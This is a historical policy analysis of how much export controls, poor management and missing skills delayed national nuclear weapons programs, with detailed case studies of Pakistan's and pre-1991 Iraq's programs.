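Few countries have made their first bomb using centrifuges, which is surprising if the basic centrifuge is so easy to build. Of the ten countries that succeeded in Hymans's timeline, only Pakistan made its first weapon with uranium from centrifuges. The others used plutonium or different enrichment methods. Iraq and Libya sought centrifuges for weapons and failed, and Iran worked on them for decades without building a bomb.

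Kemp argues that most governments capable of building a bomb do not want to. He told MIT News that they seem content to know they could, and that most would rather keep their economic and political ties than have a bomb. This is convincing for countries such as Italy and Sweden, but it cannot explain Iraq or Libya, whose failures he attributes to weak institutions. Together, motives and institutions can explain why nearly any country did not build a bomb, which makes his argument hard to test.

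Building the first working centrifuge may also be the easy part. Kemp's 25 months cover only the development of the machine, while the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that reaching significant production with centrifuges took an average of 14 years. Some of the roughly twelve-year difference must reflect low priority, political hesitation and export controls themselves. But a program that switches routes needs a whole plant, so 25 months is far too short an estimate for its second route.

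Another weakness is that Kemp studied only countries that had succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, so his cases show that success is possible but not how often countries that try succeed. Fourteen unaided successes would be much less impressive if forty countries had tried than if only fourteen had. In Sokolski's book, Kemp criticizes policymakers for drawing lessons only from the latest cases of proliferation. His twenty cases are better than four or five, but they still leave out the countries that failed. Many of his examples, such as Sweden, Japan and Australia, were also industrial countries with good engineers, so they are a poor guide to what "nearly all states" can do. China and India, which were much poorer, are better evidence for his claim.

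*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable procurement. Kemp counters that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran had begun their own programs before they got outside help, and he thinks Pakistan and Iran would almost certainly have succeeded alone. That can't be tested, but all of these countries chose to buy, which suggests that their officials expected home production to be slower or less certain. The officials may have been wrong, since Kemp and Montgomery both believe the stolen design probably slowed Pakistan down. A country can also outgrow its dependence on foreign suppliers. Researchers cited by Quartz found that North Korea now makes critical centrifuge parts itself.

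### Brazil, Argentina and South Africa

Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954. Burr writes that the American authorities in occupied Germany turned down the purchase, although the machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, President Ernesto Geisel's government drew up a plan in September 1974 to acquire the whole nuclear fuel cycle, at that time only for civilian purposes. West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with power stations and fuel-cycle plants under IAEA safeguards.

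The United States then pressed West Germany to restrict what it transferred. By late 1978, Geisel had authorized a secret parallel program outside safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. *Brazilian Navy Nuclear Program* reports that the navy's engineers enriched their first milligrams of uranium in 1982. In 1987, President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The substitute program took about four years to enrich its first uranium and about nine to reach the announcement.

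American pressure may not have delayed Brazil at all. The enrichment method that came with the German deal failed, and after 15 years the civilian program had produced little besides an unfinished reactor, as Kaplow notes. If Brazil had relied on its supplier, it might still have had no enrichment in 1987. Engineers cannot be sure in advance that their preferred route is the fastest, although the invented example assumes it is, and a refusal may save them from a bad purchase. Brazilians have long celebrated their enrichment program as home-grown, though Kemp writes that German engineers appear to have helped with the centrifuges.

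Argentina, like Brazil, had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could expect little nuclear trade with the United States after Congress required full-scope safeguards in 1978. In November 1983 it announced a breakthrough in uranium enrichment using gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs far more electricity than centrifuges. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the CIA judged in 1985 that Argentina had shown the method worked but would not have a fully operational plant until 1987 or 1988, about four years after the announcement. Argentina may not have wanted a bomb. A 1984 American assessment quoted by the archive found no program to develop or test nuclear explosives.

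South Africa fits the pattern least well. Its government announced its own enrichment process in 1970, before suppliers had agreed on any common rules, so their later refusals cannot explain the decision to develop it. Kemp dates the highly enriched uranium for its first weapons to 1977, and by Hymans's dates it had a bomb in 1979. South Africa also worked on centrifuges, and Kemp thinks technically sound help from experienced German engineers brought a useful centrifuge capability closer.

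### What outsiders could no longer see

Switching routes often made a program harder to watch. Inspectors would have had access to the plants that West Germany promised Brazil, but not to the parallel program that Geisel approved. Digital Archive's *Argentina’s Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falkland’s Defeat* (1982) records that American intelligence already knew Argentina wanted an independent fuel cycle and was routinely scrutinizing the country. But the CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) called the announcement of Argentina's enrichment capability "sudden" and noted that it had apparently surprised the country's incoming government.

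Centrifuge plants are much harder to find than reactors. When Union Carbide wrote its report in 1960, it knew of nobody who had run even two connected centrifuges. The Soviet Union had opened a centrifuge plant three years earlier, but the United States did not learn of it for about 34 years, according to Kemp in Sokolski's book. China began its centrifuge program in 1961, yet an American estimate written after China's first nuclear test in 1964 confidently stated that China had no centrifuge technology.

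Programs that bought from abroad were easier to discover. American agencies learned of Iran's program within about six years but did not notice Libya's for about 16. Much of what they eventually knew about Libya's came from its dealings with Khan's network, which they were watching. Kemp fears that closing such networks will leave future programs with fewer foreign contacts through which they could be discovered. However, the Soviet Union and China were large, closed countries, and a small state under regular inspection might find secrecy harder. On the other hand, Kemp's record cannot include programs that outsiders have not found.

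A refusal can therefore delay the bomb and still leave other governments less time to respond. In the invented example, suppose outsiders would have noticed the program in year 2 of its preferred route, six years before the bomb. If the program switches routes at the start and outsiders notice it only in year 8, the bomb arrives in year 11, three years later than it would have, but governments have three years to respond instead of six.

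## Poor management and missing skills as rival explanations

A nuclear program can be slow because nobody will sell to it, or because it is badly run and short of skilled people. Kemp blames weak institutions for Libya's failure and possibly Iraq's, and Hymans explains most of the slowdown since 1970 in a similar way. If they are right, export controls have been credited with delays caused by the governments running the programs.

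### Hymans's theory of interference

Building a bomb takes many careful, committed people, and Hymans thinks getting them to work well together is harder than finding the right technology. Scientists and engineers need ample resources, control over how they work, and an emotional commitment to the project, which usually comes from national pride.

Whether they get these depends largely on the state. Hymans's scale runs from states with what he calls legal-rational institutions, where rules and professional bodies restrain the ruler, to "neo-patrimonial" states, where the ruler governs through personal loyalty and can intervene almost anywhere. A neo-patrimonial ruler who is impatient for the bomb may set impossible deadlines, overturn technical plans or put a loyal relative in charge. The scientists then lose control of their work and eventually their motivation, which slows the program.

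The theory predicts that a badly run program would be slow, and might fail, even without export controls. It also predicts that foreign help would greatly speed up a well-run program but do much less for a badly run one, and might even harm it. Hymans's best case is Yugoslavia, which received generous help under few controls and still failed. Argentina under Juan Perón is another case. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, recounts how Perón alienated the country's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to know nuclear secrets. Perón lost power in 1955, nearly two decades before suppliers agreed on their first trigger list. Argentina could hardly have bought everything it wanted at the time, but limits on supply don't explain why Perón trusted Richter.

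Hymans also considers inexperience and wavering governments as internal causes of delay. Inexperience explains little, because most countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were entering a new field. A wavering government does not always slow a program either. Several French prime ministers tried to set aside the 1954 decision to build a bomb, and France still tested one within six years.

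### Skills that documents cannot carry

Even a well-run program may lack people who know how to do the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If everyone who had it died without training successors, later designers would have to partly reinvent the weapon.

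The first bomb designers underestimated how much practical skill they would need. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people.

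The Soviet Union and Britain then tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs and gave the work top priority, but took four years, slightly longer than the original project. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the Soviet design chief, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took five years. Its first plans were for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the program had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers.

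These comparisons do not isolate the effect of missing skills, because both countries also had to produce fissile material. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, is a better case. It had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge and the American stock of fissile material, and no supplier was refusing it anything. Its first two nuclear tests still failed, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. But its designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs, and they might have succeeded if they had copied an existing one.

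Some evidence suggests that the necessary skills may not be so hard to acquire. MacKenzie acknowledges that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the designers insisted that written knowledge and computer models were not enough. But some may have exaggerated the need for practical experience, since it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing.

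Nobody has measured how many years missing skills add to a program. Dennis concludes that missing skills make a program fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably do not stop it.

Missing skills are only partly a rival explanation to denial. Suppliers can refuse to train foreign engineers or to send their own, and if a country lacks skills for that reason, denial caused the delay. Manufacturers can also build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of a technique for copying DNA that once required an unusually gifted technician in each laboratory but can now be done by a machine that laboratories buy. A buyer refused such a machine would have to develop the skill through years of practice.

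### Rulers who answer to nobody

The governments that seek nuclear weapons may be unusually bad at building them. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that "personalistic" dictators, who dominate their government, have more reason to want the bomb and face fewer constraints in pursuing it. A dictator who fears a coup may prefer nuclear weapons to a capable army, because nuclear scientists are unlikely to overthrow him. Few people at home can object to the program's cost or the isolation it brings.

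In a 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks report that personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their country-years, against 2.1 percent for other governments. Another list of weapons programs gives 5.4 and 2.7 percent. These gaps could mean that personalist regimes are slow, because every year a program continues counts as another year of pursuit. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the yearly chance of starting a program, which in one model was about two and a half times as high for personalist regimes. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list.

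They also expect these regimes to run their programs inefficiently, but do not test this. Personal rule does not always mean weak institutions. Stalin dominated the Soviet Union, but the country had a highly developed bureaucracy and built a bomb in four years.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya, argues that weak states cannot oversee their own programs. Hymans describes nearly the opposite problem, in which the ruler intervenes too much, but both problems can have the same cause. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes personalist leaders as dominating decisions at the expense of formal state institutions. A ruler who has weakened those institutions may have nobody competent to check what his scientists tell him. Perón's trust in Richter fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Hymans's.

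Outside pressure may even have contributed to the poor management of later projects. Miller found that the threat of American sanctions mainly deterred governments that depended on the United States. If many of those governments were well run, the threat would have left weaker states to start most of the later projects. Bad management could then have slowed those projects after outside pressure had kept out the states most likely to succeed quickly.

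### The objections to Hymans

The reviewers of Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) accept that management matters but question how much it explains. Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union and China were both neo-patrimonial and still built bombs fairly quickly. The United States was fastest, although it scores below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses.

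Fuhrmann also complains that Hymans's case studies give too little attention to rival explanations. Hymans maintains that his theory explains at least as much as export controls, safeguards and the nonproliferation regime do, but Fuhrmann says this does not follow from the analysis.

The other critic, Gaurav Kampani, objects that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone for the first six years, yet they achieved little. He puts more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled staff and weak industry. He also asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. Because the ruler and the country's institutions were the same in each case, the difference must come from how hard each technology was, how much Saddam interfered in it, or how easily Iraq could buy what it needed.

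Hymans replies that institutions "are not destiny." In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from political interference, and the program did best when a faction that favored more orderly government had the upper hand over Mao. Hymans agrees that researchers should weigh management against other causes, but says scholars had not developed most of the rival arguments far enough to test. That is reasonable for a book published in 2012, but it leaves open how much of the slowdown export controls caused.

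Fuhrmann lists ten countries with low scores on the index: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. The table groups the seventeen projects in Hymans's timeline by whether the country is on that list and by when the project began.

| Countries | Project began | Projects | Successes | Years of work | Success rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | Before 1970 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 10.5% |
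| Low score | 1970 or later | 8 | 2 | 146 | 1.4% |
| Others | Before 1970 | 5 | 5 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Others | 1970 or later | 2 | 1 | 13 | 7.7% |

Weak institutions alone cannot explain why the success rate among low-scoring countries fell from 10.5 to 1.4 percent. Suppliers' refusals are one possible cause of the drop. But the earlier rate is based only on China and India, which were much larger than most of the later countries. Hymans also considers the index very crude and thinks India had strong institutions in the 1960s and 1970s.

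If India and China both count as better-run states, no badly run state started before 1970. The timeline then can't separate the effects of bad management from those of anything else that changed around that time, including export controls. The reasoning may also be circular, because researchers can easily call a program well run once it has succeeded. Hymans admits that other researchers would find it hard to repeat his judgments of how well each state was run.

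The two later projects outside the low-scoring group give conflicting evidence. South Africa succeeded in five years by Hymans's dates, or eight by MacKenzie's, while suppliers were tightening their rules. South Korea gave up after France canceled its reprocessing plant and the United States threatened its reactors.

### How denial and poor management combine

Denial and poor management can make each other worse. As Montgomery argues, export controls can hold back a country that cannot make its own parts, and a badly run program takes longer to learn how to make them.

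In a hypothetical example, a well-run program could buy an item and put it to use in one year, or make it in three. A badly run program would need ten years to make it. If suppliers refuse to sell, the delay to the badly run program depends on how quickly it could have put a purchased item to use.

| Program | Time if it buys | Time if it makes the item | Delay from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
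| Badly run, item is easy to use | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Badly run, item needs skilled operators | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years |

If the item is easy to use, bad management alone delays the program by one year and a refusal alone delays it by two. Together they delay it by nine, because a badly run program that is refused the item takes ten years instead of one. Six of those nine years occur only because the program has both problems, so historians cannot sensibly attribute them to either one.

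If the item needs skilled operators, a refusal delays the badly run program by only two years, because it would have struggled with the item anyway. Hymans expects badly run programs to struggle in this way with much of the foreign assistance they get. Fuhrmann thinks Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better with more peaceful nuclear assistance, because it would have trained their people. The two scholars disagree partly about whether a weak state can learn from what it buys. Denial delays such a state most when the item would replace a skill the state lacks, and least when the item is useless without that skill.

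### Evidence that could separate the causes

The best comparison would be between two similar programs, one badly run with free access to suppliers and the other well run but unable to buy. Yugoslavia comes close to the badly run program. South Africa is the nearest example of the well-run one, but it had announced its own enrichment process four years before the date from which Hymans counts its program. Most programs since 1970 have been both badly run and short of willing suppliers, so evidence from inside individual programs is more useful than comparisons between them.

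Delivery dates are especially useful for separating the effect of supplier restraint from that of poor management or missing skills. If engineers waited for a part and moved ahead soon after it arrived, the supplier's refusal probably caused the delay. If they still could not use the equipment years after it arrived, the program probably lacked the skills or the management. The same test works for smuggled goods, since we can see what a program was able to do once it got around the controls.

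If a program was just as late with tasks that needed no imports, suppliers are unlikely to be the main cause of its slowness. A change of leadership can also help identify the cause if the export rules stay the same. If progress collapses under the new director, that suggests interference. Years of fruitless work that nobody reviews suggest a lack of oversight.

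## Pakistan's enrichment program

Pakistan's leaders decided in January 1972 to build a bomb, weeks after the country lost a war with India and the territory that became Bangladesh. The new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, put Munir Ahmad Khan in charge of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Over the next eighteen years, suppliers canceled a reprocessing plant, blocked shipments of centrifuge parts and suspended aid. British and American files record the dates of many of these measures, and in 1981 an American official estimated how much delay they had caused.

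### The French reprocessing plant

The commission first planned to make its bomb from plutonium. Kroenig dates the start of French help to 1974, and France agreed to supply a large reprocessing plant at Chashma under IAEA safeguards. By early 1977, Canada had cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, according to *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), a summary of British government papers. France was also willing to withdraw by then, but British officials doubted that Pakistan would compromise before its election on 7 March.

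Historians date the cancellation differently, partly because France never announced it. Stewart writes that France told Pakistan of its decision in March 1977. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, dates the end of the contract to 1978. The French foreign minister told his American counterpart in May 1978 that the deal was off, but in July he said he had sent an envoy to Islamabad to seek a delay. By September, French officials were calling the decision final but would not put it in writing because they feared their political opponents at home, according to American cables described by the National Security Archive (2011).

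Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone but effectively gave up in 1980. France had left little more than an empty building, which stood unused for decades. The refusal clearly stopped the plant, but it may not have delayed the bomb.

A high estimate of the delay assumes that France had delivered the reprocessing plant and that Pakistan had needed ten years, the average for reprocessing in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's data. Starting in 1974, Pakistan would have had plutonium in 1984, six years before the date Hymans and Kroenig give for its first weapon. But inspectors would have monitored the plant, and they already monitored Pakistan's only power reactor, which Canada had built near Karachi. Pakistan would have had to cheat or expel them to use the plutonium in a bomb. Its own reactor, outside safeguards, was not ready until 1998. If Pakistan had kept its promises to France,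 the plant would have supplied no plutonium for a bomb, so losing it would not have delayed the program.

### The stolen centrifuge designs

Pakistan's enrichment project began several years before the French cancellation. A.Q. Khan worked from 1972 for a Dutch laboratory under contract to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He stole centrifuge designs there and was back in Pakistan by 1976 to run an enrichment project. The Washington Institute writes that the centrifuge project got a boost in 1978, when American pressure closed off the plutonium route.

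Mansoor Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), which draws on Munir Khan's personal papers, dates the turn to enrichment earlier still. By Ahmed's account, the commission had already picked the centrifuge as its most promising enrichment method when A.Q. Khan wrote to Bhutto in September 1974 to offer his help. Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, more than three years before the French deal finally collapsed. Ahmed describes plutonium and enrichment as complementary routes whose priority changed over time. Pakistan therefore started its second route before it lost the first, as a government that expected a refusal would. This is the best reason to think the French cancellation delayed Pakistan by much less than six years.

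The stolen designs both helped and hindered Pakistan. Urenco had abandoned that type of centrifuge before Khan took the plans, which were incomplete and partly wrong. According to Montgomery, who draws on Ahmed, Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine for Khan's and then had to change all its enrichment plans.

These problems help explain why, by Kemp's estimate, Pakistan needed six years for its imported centrifuge design, while simple home-grown designs took an average of two. But Khan, quoted by the Acronym Institute, said his team had working prototypes "within two years," and Stewart also writes that Pakistan was producing functional centrifuges by 1978. The accounts are consistent if Khan meant the first machines that ran and Kemp meant a finished design.

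The four-year difference probably overstates the delay caused by the stolen design. Many of the countries in Kemp's average had better engineers and stronger industry than Pakistan, which might have needed more than two years even for a simple machine. If Pakistan did lose time, it was because it chose a foreign design over its own, not because suppliers refused to sell.

Choosing Khan's more complex centrifuge made Pakistan's program easier to delay. Unlike a basic centrifuge, it needed parts that Pakistan could not yet make well, so Pakistani engineers bought them abroad, where governments could block the sales.

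### The British discovery

Britain was slow to restrict inverter exports. Stewart found that British officials suspected by 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for an enrichment plant, though a newspaper report summarized in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) dates the discovery to 1977. Because the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not meeting, Britain acted alone and announced a ban in November 1978, after at least one shipment had left.

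Britain then approached other governments one at a time. It started with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which British officials believed made suitable inverters. It then approached six more countries that might be able to make them, including Canada, Japan and Sweden. Officials left out other possible makers, including the Soviet Union, China, Israel and South Africa. The State Department worried that some governments with nuclear ambitions of their own might tell the Pakistanis.

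The replies show why a common list would have helped. Sweden was unsure how to control goods not on the suppliers' list. West German officials thought their export controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. They tightened the rules on inverters only after further American approaches in 1979. The National Security Archive suggests that the British effort was "too little, too late." In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might get the main parts it still lacked for a significant enrichment plant.

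Roughly two years passed between the first warning and the British ban. In that time Khan's project went from stolen plans to working centrifuges, and Khan later dated its first enrichment of uranium to April 1978. According to Ahmed, Munir Khan expected suppliers to tighten their rules, so in 1975 he ordered the commission to acquire what the centrifuge project needed within two years. Controls imposed in 1976 would have come when the project had far less equipment, though nobody has estimated how much they would have delayed it.

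Britain's commercial interests also worked against its own policy. According to Craig, the government insisted on selling India Jaguar strike aircraft worth about £1 billion, even though the United States objected that the sale would alarm Pakistan. That same year, Parliament approved a large reprocessing plant in Britain, and the Pakistani press asked why Pakistan could not have one too.

### An official estimate of two years

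The United States began its own campaign in November 1978 and made about 300 demarches (formal diplomatic requests) over the next three years, asking governments to stop particular exports to Pakistan. Williamson (1981) assessed the results for American intelligence agencies in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*. He worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had initiated nearly all the requests.

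The campaign was meant to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers by forcing them to make things they would rather have bought, not to stop the program. Poor management and missing skills are usually treated as alternatives to supply denial in explaining why a program was slow, but here American officials were counting on them to make denial work.

Williamson concluded that the difficulties had delayed enrichment by about two years. He thought the delay to reprocessing was probably shorter. The lack of one alloy had almost halted production of reactor fuel outside safeguards, but the campaign had not seriously impeded most other work. His examples include France stopping nine-tenths of one order of centrifuge parts and Switzerland seizing about 500 parts, the first shipment of an order for some 6,500.

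This is the most direct estimate of delay for any part of Pakistan's program. It comes from an official who had access to secret intelligence, but whose agency ran the campaign. The figure looks high for a period of only 33 months, from November 1978 to August 1981. A 24-month delay would mean that Pakistan achieved in that time what it could otherwise have done in nine months. Williamson may have included delays he expected from recently blocked orders, or from the tighter American export controls that accompanied the requests. He also could not know whether Pakistan would later make up some of the time.

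Other American officials were less hopeful. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, the Carter administration discovered the enrichment program late, in 1978, and came to see that export controls could not disrupt it enough. A former official told Hibbs (*Pakistan's Bomb*, 2008) that in the end they could only "slow down and increase the cost of the program."

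### Chinese help

While Western governments blocked parts, China supplied what Pakistan lacked. A.Q. Khan met senior Chinese nuclear officials in September 1976, when he traveled to Beijing for Mao Zedong's funeral. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that Pakistan helped China with its lagging enrichment program and eventually with a plant at Hanzhong. In return, China provided uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. Pakistan could thus trade stolen European technology for help that it could not buy in the West.

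China's help went well beyond that and, in Kroenig's data, included a weapon design. In written accounts that the *Washington Post* reported in 2009, Khan said that China had also given Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If he was right, blocking centrifuge parts could have delayed only the bombs after those two. Khan had his own reasons for telling the story, including wanting to show that the Pakistani state knew about his dealings.

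In November 1978 the State Department mistakenly doubted that China would help Pakistan get the bomb, and planned to raise its concerns with Beijing later. In the early 1980s, according to Hibbs, Washington asked West Germany and France to make their civilian nuclear trade with China conditional on China ending this help, but they refused. The United States then negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with China, but declined to put it into effect when new evidence of Chinese sales to Pakistan emerged. Supplier states could do little while China, a nuclear-armed state outside their group, was willing to help Pakistan.

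### The Afghan war

The United States suspended all aid to Pakistan except food in April 1979, under a law aimed at countries acquiring enrichment technology. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress waived the law for five years. Aid would still stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon, as the National Security Archive notes.

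American officials knew about Pakistan's program. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, with what he called "incontrovertible intelligence" about it, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out parts useful for setting off a nuclear weapon, but his only penalty was deportation (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

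It is unclear how much this tolerance sped up the bomb. Richard Barlow, a former CIA analyst, says the United States stopped pressing European governments because those governments could point to its own ambiguous policy. Hibbs disagrees, citing American cables he collected from 1978 to the late 1980s that urged other countries to tighten their controls. According to the books Hibbs reviews, Pakistan diverted some of the money restored by the waiver to nuclear projects, but the waiver did not end the effort to block parts.

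Hibbs also doubts that cutting off aid would have stopped the program. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Pakistan did not fully depend on the United States for its security, and it could turn to China. His argument is persuasive, but a cutoff might still have delayed the bomb by leaving the government short of money. One official whom Hibbs quotes concedes that a cutoff might have slowed Pakistan's purchases.

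In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the United States cut off aid again. Pakistan did not test until 28 May 1998, two weeks after India had tested. India's decision to test and Pakistan's fear of sanctions explain that timing more than any shortage of parts does.

### How long the delay was

The evidence is consistent with a delay to Pakistan's first bomb of zero to about six years, and two years is the best-supported estimate. The low end assumes that the blocked parts did not delay the first bomb, because Pakistan had Chinese uranium or because its weapon design work was slow. The high end assumes that France would have finished the reprocessing plant by 1984 and that Pakistan would have defied the inspectors. The delays to the uranium and plutonium routes should not be added together, because Pakistan was pursuing both at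 once and needed only one to succeed.

Even six years would explain only about half of the gap between Pakistan's eighteen years and Harney's engineering estimate. Feroz Khan, a former Pakistani officer who wrote a history of the program, points to internal causes. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, these include abrupt changes of government, purges of Bengali and Ahmadi staff, Zia's restrictive supervision, and the rivalry between A.Q. Khan's laboratory and Munir Khan's commission.

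Historians disagree about the length of the delay partly because they use different end dates. Pakistani accounts say the commission successfully tested a bomb design without its nuclear core in 1983, and some writers date a usable weapon to the middle or late 1980s. If Pakistan could have assembled a bomb in 1985, the French plant would have saved it a year at most. Old forecasts are also poor baselines. In November 1978 an Indian diplomat estimated that Pakistan was two or three years from a nuclear capability. Treating that estimate as the schedule Pakistan would have met without export denial would imply that denial caused a delay of about a decade.

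Accounts of the program also rely on witnesses defending their own or their organization's work. A.Q. Khan claimed most of the credit for the bomb, while Ahmed's account, which draws on Munir Khan's papers, gives much of it to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. Williamson was judging his own agency's work. The British and American files record what governments tried to block, but only Pakistani workshop records could show how long the engineers waited for each part and whether everything else they needed was ready when it arrived.

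## Iraq's nuclear program before 1991

Iraq's program left the kind of internal records that historians of Pakistan's program lack. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up everything connected with nuclear weapons, and sent inspectors to check. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997) counted 573 inspections by 34 IAEA teams between May 1991 and July 1997. The inspectors read monthly progress reports, searched the remains of the bombed plants, and questioned the scientists who had run them.

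Iraq resisted the inspections for years. Iraqi crews buried equipment or moved it between sites in convoys, and guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed one convoy leaving, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. In September 1991 the inspectors seized a large cache of documents, but Iraqi officials took most of it back for about six hours and removed files on weapon design. Much of what Iraq was still hiding came out only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the program, defected. Albright, who had taken part in the inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages.

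The IAEA (1997) concluded in its consolidated report to the Security Council that it had a technically coherent picture of the program, but some gaps remained. The centrifuge team left very few technical reports, and no document confirms how far weapon design had progressed when the work stopped. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, added testimony from senior officials in *Nuclear* (2004).

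### Reactors from France and Italy

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor instead, known as Osirak. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) explains that Osirak was much less suited to making plutonium. Italy supplied hot cells. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the reactor would have been under inspection.

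France had also agreed to supply highly enriched uranium as fuel. In the late 1970s it tried to substitute a new low-enriched fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Iraq objected and the new fuel was not yet on the market. In 1980 France sent about 12 kilograms of the highly enriched fuel.

Natural uranium was easy to buy. Between 1979 and 1982 Iraq bought it from Portugal, Niger and Brazil. Niger and Brazil were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time and had no duty to tell the IAEA about their sales. Iraq reported only some of the shipments.

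On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor before it had started up. Iraq tried to buy a replacement but found no seller. France eventually declined to rebuild the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Israel's strike blocked the plutonium route for the moment and the suppliers' refusals kept it blocked, an effect that neither would have had alone.

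### The choice of an old enrichment method

In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and recommended electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War. According to Albright, they recommended it because the Americans had since published much of the technology, export control lists did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes. The scientists knew that the method was expensive, needed a lot of labor and would take years of research.

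The IAEA found that Iraq left centrifuges and lasers out of its first plan because they were more technically complex and required export-controlled equipment. This is unusually direct evidence that controls changed a program's choice of enrichment method. It does not show that controls alone determined the choice, since Iraq's planners also thought centrifuges were too difficult for their engineers. Their second choice, gaseous diffusion, also required many controlled items.

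Once Iraq had chosen the electromagnetic method, export controls could do little to slow it. In April 1987 a Yugoslav firm signed a contract for about $110 million to construct buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for the first production plant. Iraqi builders copied the design for a second plant at Sharqat without foreign help. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that the program's managers had avoided foreign assistance altogether because the risk of discovery far outweighed the technical benefit. If that is true, they passed up help that some suppliers might have given.

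The method worked badly. Iraq had planned to install 24 of the larger machines at Tarmiya by December 1990, but installed eight. Albright calculated that in their best month, these eight produced about 5 percent of what their designers had intended. From the first experiments to the war, the electromagnetic program made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium.

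In a 1987 study, an Iraqi planner estimated that Tarmiya would produce enough material for a first bomb by about January 1993 if it started with natural uranium, or by August 1991 if it started with low-enriched uranium. Iraq looked abroad for a stock of low-enriched uranium outside safeguards, including in Brazil, and apparently failed to get one. By the study's estimate, that failure would have delayed the first bomb by about 17 months. But the machines at Tarmiya were running so poorly that better starting material could not yet have saved nearly that much time. Iraq already owned a similar quantity of safeguarded low-enriched uranium from Italy and did not divert it.

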